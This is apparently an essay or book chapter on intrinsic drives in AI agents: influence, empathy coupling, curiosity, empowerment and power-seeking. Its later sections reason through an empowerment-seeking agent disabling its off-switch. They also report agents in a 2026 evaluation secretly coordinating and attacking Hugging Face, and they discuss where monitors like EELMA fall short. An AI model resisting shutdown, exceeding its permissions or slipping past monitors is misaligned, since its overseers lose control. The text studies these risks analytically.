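The influence reward depends on how much a partner's behaviour changes, but not on whether the partner gains from the change. A truthful signal that sends a partner to an apple earns the sender the same reward as a false one that sends it to bare ground, if the partner believes both. An agent can also earn the reward by threatening its partner, because making the partner run away changes where it goes.

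Designers can use such influence against its target. Jaques and colleagues mention a video-game opponent, designed by Christian Guckelsberger and colleagues, that tries to increase its influence over the player's next state while reducing the player's empowerment. In practice, the drive for influence mostly kept it close to the player.

In the clearest case of apparent kindness in Jaques and colleagues' experiments, one agent could either open a box that trapped another agent or collect apples from an unlimited supply. An agent that sought only apples never opened the box, while one with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs. The influence reward spiked when the box opened, because the trapped agent could suddenly behave differently. The influencer helped because freeing its partner was the only available way to have a large effect on it. Shutting a free agent in a box would also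 change its behaviour abruptly, but the experiment didn't offer that choice.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence through actions may be uncooperative, but argue that messages avoid the problem. A listener's actions are trained only on its own score, so it should learn to ignore messages that don't help it. The drive rewards the sender for influencing the listener, and the listener's learning makes useful messages more rewarding to send than useless ones. This protection depends on repeated meetings, as Jaques and colleagues note, because a sender that lies has no future influence to lose if it will never meet the listener again. It also depends on whether the listener can tell which messages helped.

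*PIMAEX* (2025) adds a term to the formula that multiplies an agent's influence on another agent by the reward the other receives. Shifting a partner's behaviour by 1 bit then earns 1 if the partner gains a point and −1 if it loses one. The formula can distinguish helping from harming only because it includes a measure of what is good for the partner, which the designer must supply. *PIMAEX* also counts rewards for novelty, so an agent can earn reward by leading others to unfamiliar states.

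*Wanting to be Understood* (2025) rewards agents both for influencing others and for being influenced. Its agents learned to imitate each other, which earned the most reward. Mutual imitation, like exchanging meaningless symbols, gives each agent influence but doesn't necessarily benefit either. The drive can still be a useful starting point, because agents that had it in a task with an extrinsic reward learned to coordinate, with one going where the other needed it.

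Responsive partners can also give an agent a reason to cooperate, even if its own reward gives no weight to anyone else's. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) put a learning agent into *Cleanup* with agents that imitated how much it contributed. The learner contributed much more than agents in a selfish group did, presumably because its own cleaning now led others to clean.

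### Language models that steer votes

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to play games such as *Werewolf*, in which players with hidden roles talk and then vote. In some experiments, they rewarded a model for changing other players' votes or getting them to approve a team. These rewards were extrinsic, because the designers chose which outcomes to reward, but the experiments show that language models rewarded for influence can learn to move other players' decisions towards targets that suit their side.

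Rewarding victory alone worked less reliably. In *Werewolf*, where an average reward of 1 means winning every game, the average peaked at 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38. Human judges rated the trained models' behaviour as more persuasive and more socially useful. The paper is still a draft, and one of its curves is a placeholder for an unfinished run.

The games show why persuasion isn't evidence of goodwill. Villagers and wolves can both change the group's vote, but a villager who persuades the group to vote out a wolf helps the other villagers, while a wolf who persuades it to vote out a villager harms them.

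The models also became better at working out who the other players were. In the game *Avalon*, one model's accuracy at identifying which side players were on rose from about 55% to 78%. This skill is equally useful to the evil side's assassin, who can win the game for that side by identifying a good player called Merlin.

### Seeing a partner's hunger and sharing it

Homeostasis keeps internal conditions, such as energy or temperature, within a healthy range. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man used it to test whether an agent that knows its partner is hungry will share food. They extended the experiments in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025).

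Each agent has a drive $D$ that grows as its energy moves away from a set point, and it earns reward when the drive falls:

$$r_{t+1} = \beta(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

This isn't intrinsic motivation by Oudeyer and Kaplan's stricter test, because it depends on a particular sensor that measures energy, though the agent still computes it from its own experience.

The first experiment imitates studies in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and at each step either eats or passes food to the Partner, which cannot act. Each agent's energy is high or low. An agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and then stays low until it is fed. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps.

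Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor. One knew and cared only about its own energy. Another could also see the Partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy. With affective empathy, the Possessor couldn't see the Partner's energy, but its own drive included the Partner's:

$$D = D_{\text{own}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

with $w = 0.5$. The fourth kind had both.

In this world, an agent's drive is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Suppose the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low. If the Possessor eats, its own drive stays at 0.05. If it passes the food, it runs a 10% risk of becoming low, so its expected drive is 0.35. An uncoupled Possessor therefore does better by eating, whether or not it can see that the Partner is hungry. A coupled Possessor does better by passing, because its expected total is 0.37 if it passes and 1.55 if it eats.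 If both are low, a coupled Possessor still does better by feeding itself first, because its expected total is 1.55 if it eats and 3.02 if it passes.

The trained agents behaved much as this calculation suggests. Without coupling, the Possessor rarely passed food, whether or not it could see the Partner's energy. With coupling alone, it passed food often, but couldn't tell when the Partner needed it. A Possessor with both kinds of empathy, coupling and sight of the Partner's energy, was more likely to pass food when that energy was low.

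The result was similar in two larger worlds. In one, the Possessor had to fetch food from the end of a row of cells and carry it to a trapped Partner. In the other, both agents moved freely in two dimensions, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. In both worlds, helping appeared only with coupling.

Uncoupled agents unsurprisingly didn't learn to help in the first two worlds, where the Partner can never do anything for the Possessor. They also didn't learn to help in the third, which is more informative because an agent there might benefit from keeping its partner alive so that the partner can rescue it later. They might have learned to help with more training or a better learning method, so this doesn't show that self-interest can never lead to rescue.

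Real agents can't read each other's energy directly, so each agent in the 2025 experiments had an outward expression, a list of five numbers that depended on its energy. The Possessor learned to read its own expressions and applied what it learned to the Partner's, which worked because the two agents expressed hunger in exactly the same way. In the world with a trapped Partner, both agents stayed alive for about 350 steps on average when the Possessor only observed, and for more than 2,100 when it was coupled. Strangely, coupled agents with an untrained, random reader still lasted more than 1,100 steps, a result Yoshida and Man leave for further study.

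### What the coupling adds

*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) rebuilt the experiment with a much simpler agent that plans by fixed rules instead of learning. The agent's distress is its own energy shortfall plus $\lambda$ times its partner's. Sanyal let the run continue after the partner's death so that the agent had no hidden reason to keep its partner alive.

In a one-step choice, the agent ate its food when $\lambda$ was below about 0.91 and gave it away when $\lambda$ was higher. Eating left the agent with an energy of 0.79 and its partner with 0.19, while giving the food away left them with 0.54 and 0.44. In a corridor where the agent had to fetch the food first, it helped at every positive $\lambda$ tested, down to 0.25. It stopped helping when Sanyal disconnected the coupling or sent it the wrong energy signal for its partner.

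When Sanyal made living and moving use more energy and changed how much energy food gave, the agent did not help at any coupling strength tested. The drive can give an agent a reason to help, but its surroundings can still make helping impossible in the time available.

Sanyal points out that, without coupling, the partner's state could not affect the scores this agent used to choose its actions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that observation is useless in more complex agents, which might use what they see to predict whether helping will bring benefits later.

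He also argues that coupling differs from a bonus for the partner's welfare, because the partner's distress changes the agent's internal state before it plans. The mechanisms do differ, but the designer still builds the coupling and chooses its strength. In both Sanyal's experiments and Yoshida and Man's, self-regulation drives the agent to act, and the coupling directs that action toward helping another agent.

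The connection may also fail in ways these simulations couldn't have shown. An agent whose distress is coupled to how hungry its partner looks could reduce that distress by feeding the partner or by making it look less hungry. Only feeding worked in Yoshida and Man's simulations, because an agent's expression always followed its energy. If agents could influence each other's expressions, a coupled agent might learn to hide its partner's hunger instead of feeding it.

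### Letting selection choose the reward

A designer can have a program search for rewards that work well instead of choosing the strength of the coupling. *Emerging Social Awareness* (Sequeira, Melo and colleagues, 2011) did this with two agents that competed for food. Each agent earned reward for being full and lost some for being hungry. Its reward also included two social signals. The first rewarded an agent that had eaten last for holding back while the other ate, and penalised it for eating in the other's presence. The second rewarded it for holding back and penalised it for eating even when the other agent was absent. The program searched for the weights that gave the highest combined fitness, measured by how often the agents were full and how seldom they were hungry.

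With one source of food, the optimised pair had a combined fitness of 2,356, compared with −4,030 for a pair that cared only about their own food. With two sources, sharing mattered less, and the optimised pair scored 13,970 to the selfish pair's 13,629. In a third version, one agent was stronger and always won contests over the food, but the optimised pair still shared and scored 8,019, compared with 442 for the selfish pair.

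The stronger agent did not need to share for its own sake. It shared because Sequeira and colleagues had built turn-taking into the signals and set the search to maximise the two agents' combined fitness. The search determined only how much weight the signals had.

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), each agent playing *Cleanup* or *Harvest* had a small neural network that turned the recent rewards of all five players into an intrinsic reward. The agents learned how to act during their games, while evolution adjusted the weights of these networks over a longer period. Depending on the weights, an agent could be rewarded for others' success, penalised for it or unaffected by it.

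Evolution did little to produce cooperation when each agent had its own reward network, selection favoured individual success, and agents met at random. In *Cleanup*, these agents did no better than agents without reward networks, which scored about 0 in total. In *Harvest*, they did moderately better. Wang and colleagues explain that the individual networks tended to evolve to be selfish, as evolutionary theory would predict.

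Either of two changes produced cooperation. The first was to match cooperative agents with each other, so that those who contributed didn't lose out to those who didn't. Matching had no effect on agents without reward networks. The second was to give all five players in a game the same reward network and select networks by the group's total score. This worked about as well as matching, even when players met at random.

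In *Cleanup*, a fairly simple reward for others' success seemed enough for agents to cooperate. *Harvest* seemed to need a more complicated network, perhaps because agents also had to discourage overpicking. The results show that evolution can find a cooperative reward without anyone writing it by hand. But the agents could see each other's rewards perfectly, and the researchers chose either which agents met or whose success counted.

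Selecting agents for the group's total score does not determine how the members share it. Wang and colleagues' agents had less equal scores in *Cleanup* than in *Harvest*, even when their total was high. When Jaques and colleagues trained agents to value the rewards of the whole group, every solution they found in *Cleanup* with a total above 20 points left at least one agent with no positive score.

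## What a capable agent following its own drives would want from people

The agents in these simulations were too simple to redesign their world or build replacements for their partners, but a far more capable AI might do both. If it followed only its own drive, it would treat people well only when that served the drive better than anything else it could do with them.

### Would a curious AI keep people because they are interesting?

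Elon Musk has argued since 2023 that curiosity would make an AI safe. In April 2023, he proposed an AI that tries to understand the universe and called it "unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe" (Fox News, *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*). When he presented his new company, xAI, that July, he said that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023).

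Musk preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because somebody would then have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI trained towards good behaviour could easily flip to the opposite. Scott Alexander replied the same month in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He saw little evidence of such reversals, and pointed out that a curious AI could flip too, into one that preferred dull moon rocks to people.

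In February 2026, Musk restated his case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He doubted that people could stay in control of AI once it was vastly more intelligent than they were, so its values would have to protect them. He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops. Patel objected that people might be more interesting than rocks without being the most interesting thing an AI could make out of the same matter. Musk answered that by eliminating humanity, the AI would gain only a few more identical robots and lose all the information about what people might have become. But Patel suggested that the AI could make a million different kinds of robots.

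Musk's answer has some force, because a civilisation is hard to recreate once it is gone, and an agent that values information has a reason not to destroy a source it hasn't finished studying. But people can be a source of information without living well. Scott Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity suffer and keep the other half as a control group. It might also dissect a few thousand people and study the rest in simulation.

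Its interest could also run out. An AI rewarded for learning progress might learn 1,000 bits in its first year of studying a town, then half as much each year as the year before. In the eighth year it would learn fewer than 8 bits, so it would get more reward from studying anything that offered 10. A town that kept changing would hold its attention longer, but the AI would then have a reason to keep the town changing, whether or not the changes suited the residents.

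Other critics object that Musk compares humanity with too few alternatives. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, argues that an AI maximising interest would compare people with every possible use of the same resources, not just with rocks. He adds that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book on superintelligence, similarly argue that happy, healthy, free people are not a very efficient way to produce truths, so an AI that cared about truth above all else would have better uses for the resources that keep them alive.

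Scott Alexander also doubts that anyone could build the intended kind of curiosity. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and many drives would produce that behaviour. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system might explore eagerly during training, but later prefer an empty solar system because it is easier to know completely. One that sought complexity might prefer random noise to people, as some curious agents prefer a television showing static. Musk doesn't specify a formula for curiosity in these interviews, and the failure to expect depends largely on the formula.

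The critics' scenarios are thought experiments, and Scott Alexander calls his essay a bit overdramatic. They show only that a curious AI could be interested in people without wanting them to live well. Musk did not rely on curiosity alone. He told Patel that he was offering probabilities, not certainties, and that he would remind Grok, xAI's model, to "expand human consciousness". That instruction adds a human value, which curiosity was supposed to make unnecessary.

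### Why agents with different goals might want the same things

An AI that sought its own empowerment might have no interest in people, but it would still need things they control. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 under the name instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. An AI that designs bridges and one that composes music have different final goals, but neither can work while switched off, and both could do more with extra computers and money.

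In 2021, Alexander Turner (not the Turner who simulated flocks) and colleagues proved a mathematical result along these lines. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a simplified account of it. The agent moves among a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and always follows the best possible policy. The power of a state $s$ is how well such an agent can do from there on average, across the many reward functions it might have:

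$$\mathrm{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V^{*}_{R}$ is the total discounted reward that the best policy earns. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, since power concerns what the agent can still bring about. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

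For example, an agent might have to choose between two doors. The left door opens onto a room from which it can reach only end state A, and the right door onto a room from which it can reach B, C or D. It can't leave an end state once it enters. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest one, so the best outcome is behind the right door three times in four. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the right room's power is 0.75, the average of the best of three draws, and the left room's power is 0.5.

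The theorem applies to any set of rewards, independent or not, and compares the ways of rearranging them among the states. If the four rewards are 10, 6, 3 and 1, there are 24 arrangements. The 10 is behind the right door in 18 of them and behind the left in the other 6. More generally, suppose the options in one part of the world include a copy of the options in another, once some states are relabelled. Then at least as many rearrangements favour the first part as favour the second, provided the agent can reach each part only by choosing to enter it. Models like this usually represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself, like A, so most rearrangements give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

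### An agent that wants options for their own sake

An agent with an ordinary goal wants options only as a means to that goal. One time in four, the agent at the two doors does best by taking the left door, even if A is shutdown. A robot whose goal is to make tea stops needing options once the tea is made. The same reasoning lies behind the proposal that an AI should increase people's options instead of its own.

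An agent whose final aim is its own empowerment always prefers the right door if its horizon is long enough to reach the end states, because it has 1.58 bits of empowerment in the room on the right and none in the room on the left. Most other agents would want the extra options as a means to another goal, but this agent wants them for their own sake, so completing a task never makes them unnecessary.

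An agent that maximizes empowerment also has a reason to keep itself running, since a disabled agent has no empowerment. If a robot has 10 bits of empowerment while it is running, and there is a 20% chance that its owner will switch it off tonight, its expected empowerment tomorrow is 8 bits. Disabling the switch would raise that to 10. The owner's reason for switching it off does not enter the calculation.

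Such an agent would still have a reason to keep a housemate able and willing to help if she reliably fetched books for it, but a mechanical arm that did the same job would be worth just as much to it. If she also flips the staircase light at random, the agent could regain control of the light by learning to predict her, by persuading her to leave the switch alone, or by disconnecting her switch. All three restore the full bit of control, so the drive alone gives it no reason to prefer the considerate ones. It would choose by how reliable each was and how each affected its other options. A more capable agent could disconnect the switch where a weaker one might have to ask.

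Not every empowerment-seeking agent would want unlimited resources. An agent whose sensor can register only 1,024 different readings can never have more than 10 bits of empowerment. If it already had all 10, more resources would be useful only for protecting them. A short horizon could also limit what it sought. Such limits might make an agent safer, but they depend on the designer's choices.

### What the theorem leaves open

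Thorstad thinks that the usual argument from instrumental convergence to catastrophe skips steps. Even if power would help an agent achieve a goal, the agent may not pursue it, and an agent that does pursue power may not pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. This is a good reply for agents that have such values, but an agent whose only aim is empowerment has nothing comparable to restrain it.

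Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering people. Alexander Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humanity could even reduce an agent's options because it would have fewer agents to interact with. That may be right for an agent that benefits from people's responses. But as with the housemate, the agent may only need people to be useful, which doesn't require them to be free.

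In another objection, Thorstad imagines engineers replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave. Each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements of the rewards favour entering it, so engineers could make these agents harmless by offering it to them. If one replies that a sophisticated agent would see all these states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will choose, and it no longer matters that shutdown is only one state.

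An empowerment-seeking agent might enter Dreamland. If it could reach any of 1,024 distinguishable states there in one step, it would have 10 bits of one-step empowerment, even if those states were pointless. Dreamland would work like the echo command, which returns whatever an agent types. But a real Dreamland would run on a computer that people could switch off, and an agent that understood this might prefer to stop them from doing so before it entered.

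Thorstad's last objection is that counting rearrangements of an agent's values doesn't show which values it is likely to have. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If he could also blackmail or murder her, three quarters of the rearrangements of his values would favour a crime. That doesn't give him a three in four chance of committing one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Training doesn't assign an AI's values at random either. The theorem describes optimal behaviour in a world with known rules and doesn't model how training shapes what a system wants, so it can't show how likely a trained system is to resist shutdown. The objection has less force against an agent built to seek empowerment, because its designer has already chosen a reward that favours having options.

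Thorstad also argues that language models understand morality too well to pursue a badly specified goal at any cost. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused. This shows that the model could recognise the moral problem in a conversation, but it doesn't show how an agent would behave during a long task.

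More recent, less reassuring evidence suggests that trained systems can seek broadly useful means as well as benefit from them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had shared a message board without permission, and that hundreds took part in the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in September that the agents had worked to improve their internet access partly because it might be generally useful, though their instructions didn't include this. But the agents had been given tasks they could not solve legitimately, and the incident doesn't show that they would seek control over humanity.

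### Measuring the empowerment of language-model agents

If power-seeking depends on the particular system, it would help to measure how much control a system is gaining. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces EELMA, a method for agents that read and write text, such as a model using a website. EELMA estimates effective empowerment from records of what an agent saw and did, without using the task's goal or score.

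EELMA picks a moment in the record and a later observation, usually only a few steps later, and estimates how much the agent's action changed the chance of that observation. If entering a password raises the chance of later seeing an administrator's page from 10% to 80%, the action contributes $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits, when that page appears. The average over many such pairs is the agent's effective empowerment.

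Simply counting outcomes doesn't work well with text, because two sentences can describe the same state in different words. EELMA therefore compares embeddings of the texts, which should be similar when the meanings are. It trains neural networks to pick out the observation that really followed from a batch that includes observations from other runs. They do this once with only the agent's earlier observation $o_t$, and once with its action $a_t$ as well. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores:

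$$\widehat{\mathcal{E}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(o_t,a_t)^{\top}\psi(o_{*}) - \phi(o_t)^{\top}\psi(o_{*})\big]$$

Here $o_*$ is the later observation, and $\phi$ and $\psi$ are the trained networks. The difference approximates the logarithm of the factor by which the action changed the chance of $o_*$.

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate empowerment directly. EELMA's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly calculated values. Rewording the descriptions of each state caused large errors in the direct counts. EELMA was generally less affected, but in one test with reworded Tower of Hanoi states, its average estimate was only 0.025 bits, compared with a directly calculated value of 0.295.

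Agents with higher estimated empowerment tended to perform better. When agents in the grid world could no longer reason in writing before acting, their empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, empowerment correlated with task reward at 0.83 to 0.94 for three of the four kinds of site. On the shopping site the two were not clearly related, perhaps because the difficulty lay in reasoning about prices. Across all the WebArena results, the correlation was only 0.39.

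To test EELMA as a warning measure, Song and colleagues changed an online shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details averaged 0.268 bits of estimated empowerment, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames. A monitor could use such increases to flag moments when an agent gains access to something important, even if nobody listed them in advance.

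A flagged action still needs interpretation, since these agents had to log in to do their job. Song and colleagues stress that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power. In one set of customer-service tasks, where every model performed badly, smaller models had higher estimates because their many different invalid requests produced many different error messages. In WebArena, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment for outside websites in about 40% of its runs on a copy of Reddit, which raised its estimated empowerment although it did poorly at the tasks. Giving a higher estimate for leaving is a flaw in a measure of skill, but it could be useful in a warning measure, since a monitor should notice when an agent leaves its test environment.

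The method has more serious limitations. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't capture indirect influence over what others believe and do, so it could miss an agent that persuades an employee to log in for it. Because effective empowerment counts only what an agent does, an agent that could take control of a system but held back during testing would also get a low score.

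## Assistants that maximise a person's empowerment

A designer who doesn't want to depend on an AI's self-interest can have it maximise a person's empowerment instead of its own. The pendulum experiment did this with two simulated agents, one of which lifted the other. Helping a person this way is harder because the assistant has to estimate their empowerment without fully knowing their abilities and plans. Since 2016, researchers have tried several estimates, which measure slightly different things and lead the assistants to fail in different ways.

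### A companion in a dungeon game

Many computer games give the player a companion that the program controls. Its behaviour usually follows a script, so it can act foolishly when the game changes. In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, designed a companion with no script and no model of the player's goals. At each turn it chooses the action $a$ that maximises a weighted sum:

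$$\alpha_P\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}^P \mid a] + \alpha_T\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}^T \mid a] + \alpha_C\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}^C \mid a]$$

Here $\mathcal{E}^P$ is the player's empowerment and $\mathcal{E}^C$ is the companion's. The middle term, $\mathcal{E}^T$, is transfer empowerment, the capacity of the channel from the companion's actions to what the player senses. The averages run over what the player and any enemies might do next. Guckelsberger and colleagues chose the weights by trial and error, using 0.5 for the player's empowerment, 0.3 for transfer empowerment and 0.2 for the companion's empowerment. They call the method coupled empowerment maximisation.

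They tried it in a simple dungeon game whose characters take turns to move, shoot or stay put. The companion computed exact empowerment two actions ahead. When an enemy was about to shoot the player, the companion killed the enemy, because a dead player has no empowerment. When the player left a room through a narrow corridor, the companion followed, although it had fewer options of its own there. Transfer empowerment caused this, since a companion left behind could no longer affect anything the player sensed. The companion also tended to stand diagonally to the player, where it didn't block her next step.

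At first, the companion protected the player only if it looked more steps ahead than the player had health points left. In most games, a character who is nearly dead moves and shoots as well as a healthy one, so her empowerment doesn't fall until she dies. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore made a character's actions take effect with a probability equal to the fraction of health remaining. Counting only her moves, a player on open floor has 2.32 bits of one-step empowerment at full health and 1 bit at half health. With this change, every wound lowers her empowerment immediately, and the companion defends her sooner.

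The companion also sometimes fled from the player, because it assumed she was as likely to shoot it as to do anything else. The researchers fixed this by excluding from the calculation any of her actions that would probably kill it. This is sensible, but it gives the companion some information about what she wants.

Guckelsberger and colleagues judged the companion by watching it in a few scenes and left tests with human players for later. The weights also permit trades that a player might not welcome. If an action raises the companion's own empowerment by 3 bits and lowers the player's by 1 bit, the first change adds 0.6 to the sum and the second subtracts only 0.5. The researchers suggest ranking the terms instead, so that the companion would consider its own empowerment only after the player's.

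In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for Asimov's three laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect people from harm and not harm them itself, to obey them, and to protect itself, in that order of priority. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) says the proposal replaced the robot's influence over the human with the human's influence over the robot. The resulting three quantities roughly match the three laws, because disabling a person lowers her empowerment, ignoring her lowers her influence over the robot, and damage to the robot lowers its own empowerment.

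A robot can give its owner full influence over which chore it does without obeying her. If it reliably does whichever of eight chores she names, she has 3 bits of influence over it. She also has 3 bits if it always does the chore listed after the one she names. She could learn to name the chore before the one she wants, but few people would call such a robot obedient.

### Moving blocks without knowing the goal

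The usual way to build an assistant is to have it infer the person's goal and then help her reach it. Du and colleagues compared this with a method they called Assistance via Empowerment, in which the assistant's reward is

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

The first term covers anything else the assistant should attend to, such as avoiding collisions, and $c$ sets the weight of the person's empowerment.

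Their first test used a grid in which heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, who always tried to walk straight towards her goal. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the goal. To estimate her empowerment, the program tried 1,000 random sequences of moves and took the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of the person and the blocks. The competing assistant kept a list of possible goals and updated their probabilities after each of her moves. Each assistant had 100 trials, and the table gives its success rate and the average number of steps in successful trials.

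| What the assistant did | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Chose between two possible goals, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Chose between two possible goals, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Treated every cell as a possible goal | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximised her empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |
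| Knew the goal | 100%, 4.10 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

An assistant that guessed the person's goal wrongly, or was unsure of it, sometimes put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so both stayed there until the trial ended. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would have moved the block because it was in her way. It could not be wrong about her goal because it did not try to guess it. But when she was trapped in the centre, she needed almost twice as many steps with it as with an assistant that had a short, correct list of possible goals. Du and colleagues accept that goal inference is better when such a list exists, and suggest combining the two methods.

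### Landing with a copilot

Du and colleagues ran a test with people using *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A program called the copilot shared the controls and could change the player's input when it estimated that a different action would work much better. It received data on the craft's motion and the player's last 20 inputs, but not on the flags.

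Computing empowerment takes too long for a game in progress, and counting distinct final states makes no sense when positions vary continuously. The program instead simulated ten random sequences of actions from the current state and measured the variance of the craft's final positions. This is a rough substitute because noise also increases variance. If a thruster can send a craft 1 metre left or right, its final position has a variance of 1 and the player has 1 bit of control. A gusty wind that throws the craft 2 metres left or right, whatever the player does, gives a variance of 4 and no control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the measure works only if noise is low and about equal everywhere.

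Twenty people practised for 25 rounds and then played 50 with each of two copilots, without knowing how they differed. Both copilots earned reward for landing in the right place, and one also earned the empowerment bonus. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it, a highly significant difference. They agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 out of 7, compared with 5.55). They also rated it higher for leaving them in control (4.7 compared with 3.6), but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

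The copilot helped mainly by slowing and steadying the craft, which nobody had told it to do. Players' comments suggest that they gave up some control over the side thrusters in return. When Du and colleagues made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in the air can reach more places than a landed one. The bonus also depended only on the state of the craft. It measured how controllable the craft was, regardless of who was controlling it, so it didn't fall when the copilot ignored the player.

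### Keeping a leader's choices open

Du and colleagues' method needed a simulator and a list of the person's possible actions. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, 2021) wanted a helper that could learn from watching. They applied the argument from instrumental convergence to helping someone else. If agents with very different goals tend to want access to many future states, a helper that preserves this access for another person will probably be useful whatever that person wants. They concede that this isn't guaranteed in any particular case.

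Their helper maximises the future choice of another agent, the leader, which they measured in three ways. Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach within $n$ steps. Entropic choice is the entropy of her state after $n$ steps, $H(S_{t+n} \mid s_t)$. Immediate choice, which takes the least computation, is the entropy of her next action. If the leader follows her usual policy and her actions have deterministic results, entropic choice equals the information her actions give about her later state. But if the results are partly random, entropic choice also counts variety she doesn't control, such as that produced by a broken remote control.

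The state of the world includes the helper's own position, which creates a loophole. Suppose the leader is locked in a cell while the helper wanders at random among five squares outside. The final state has an entropy of 2.32 bits, all of it due to the helper. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore measured the entropy that remains once the helper's actions are known:

$$EC = H(S_{t+n} \mid A_{\text{helper}}, s_t)$$

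This is zero for the locked-in leader, so the helper can raise it only by letting her out.

In one grid world, the leader could get an apple only by passing through a door, which stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper received no reward for the apple and no information that the leader wanted it. Helpers that maximised the leader's choices opened doors for the leader and moved out of its way. Across three kinds of environment, they did about as well as helpers trained on the leader's own reward, and sometimes better.

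Franzmeyer and colleagues also show that a helper with a short horizon can block the leader's path when she wants something at the end of a dead end. Within two steps, an agent on open floor can reach 13 cells, while one at the end of a narrow corridor can reach three. A helper that looks only two steps ahead therefore has a reason to stand in the entrance to keep her out. With a longer horizon, the helper takes into account that she can come back out, so letting her in reduces her choices less.

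Immediate choice can also give a lower score to a person who knows what she wants. A leader who is equally likely to take any of four steps scores 2 bits. If she sees the apple and heads towards it 97% of the time, she scores 0.24 bits. A helper that maximised this measure without restraint might therefore hide the apple.

### Helping with what a person actually does

By 2024, nobody had shown that these methods worked in complicated worlds. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the person's empowerment with her effective empowerment, the influence of the actions she actually takes. One practical reason was that an assistant can observe how she behaves but not how a better version of her would. Effective empowerment also keeps the assistant from creating options she would never use. But it depends on the person's habits, so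 someone who cooks the same dinner every night has no effective empowerment over dinner.

Their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations, has the assistant maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

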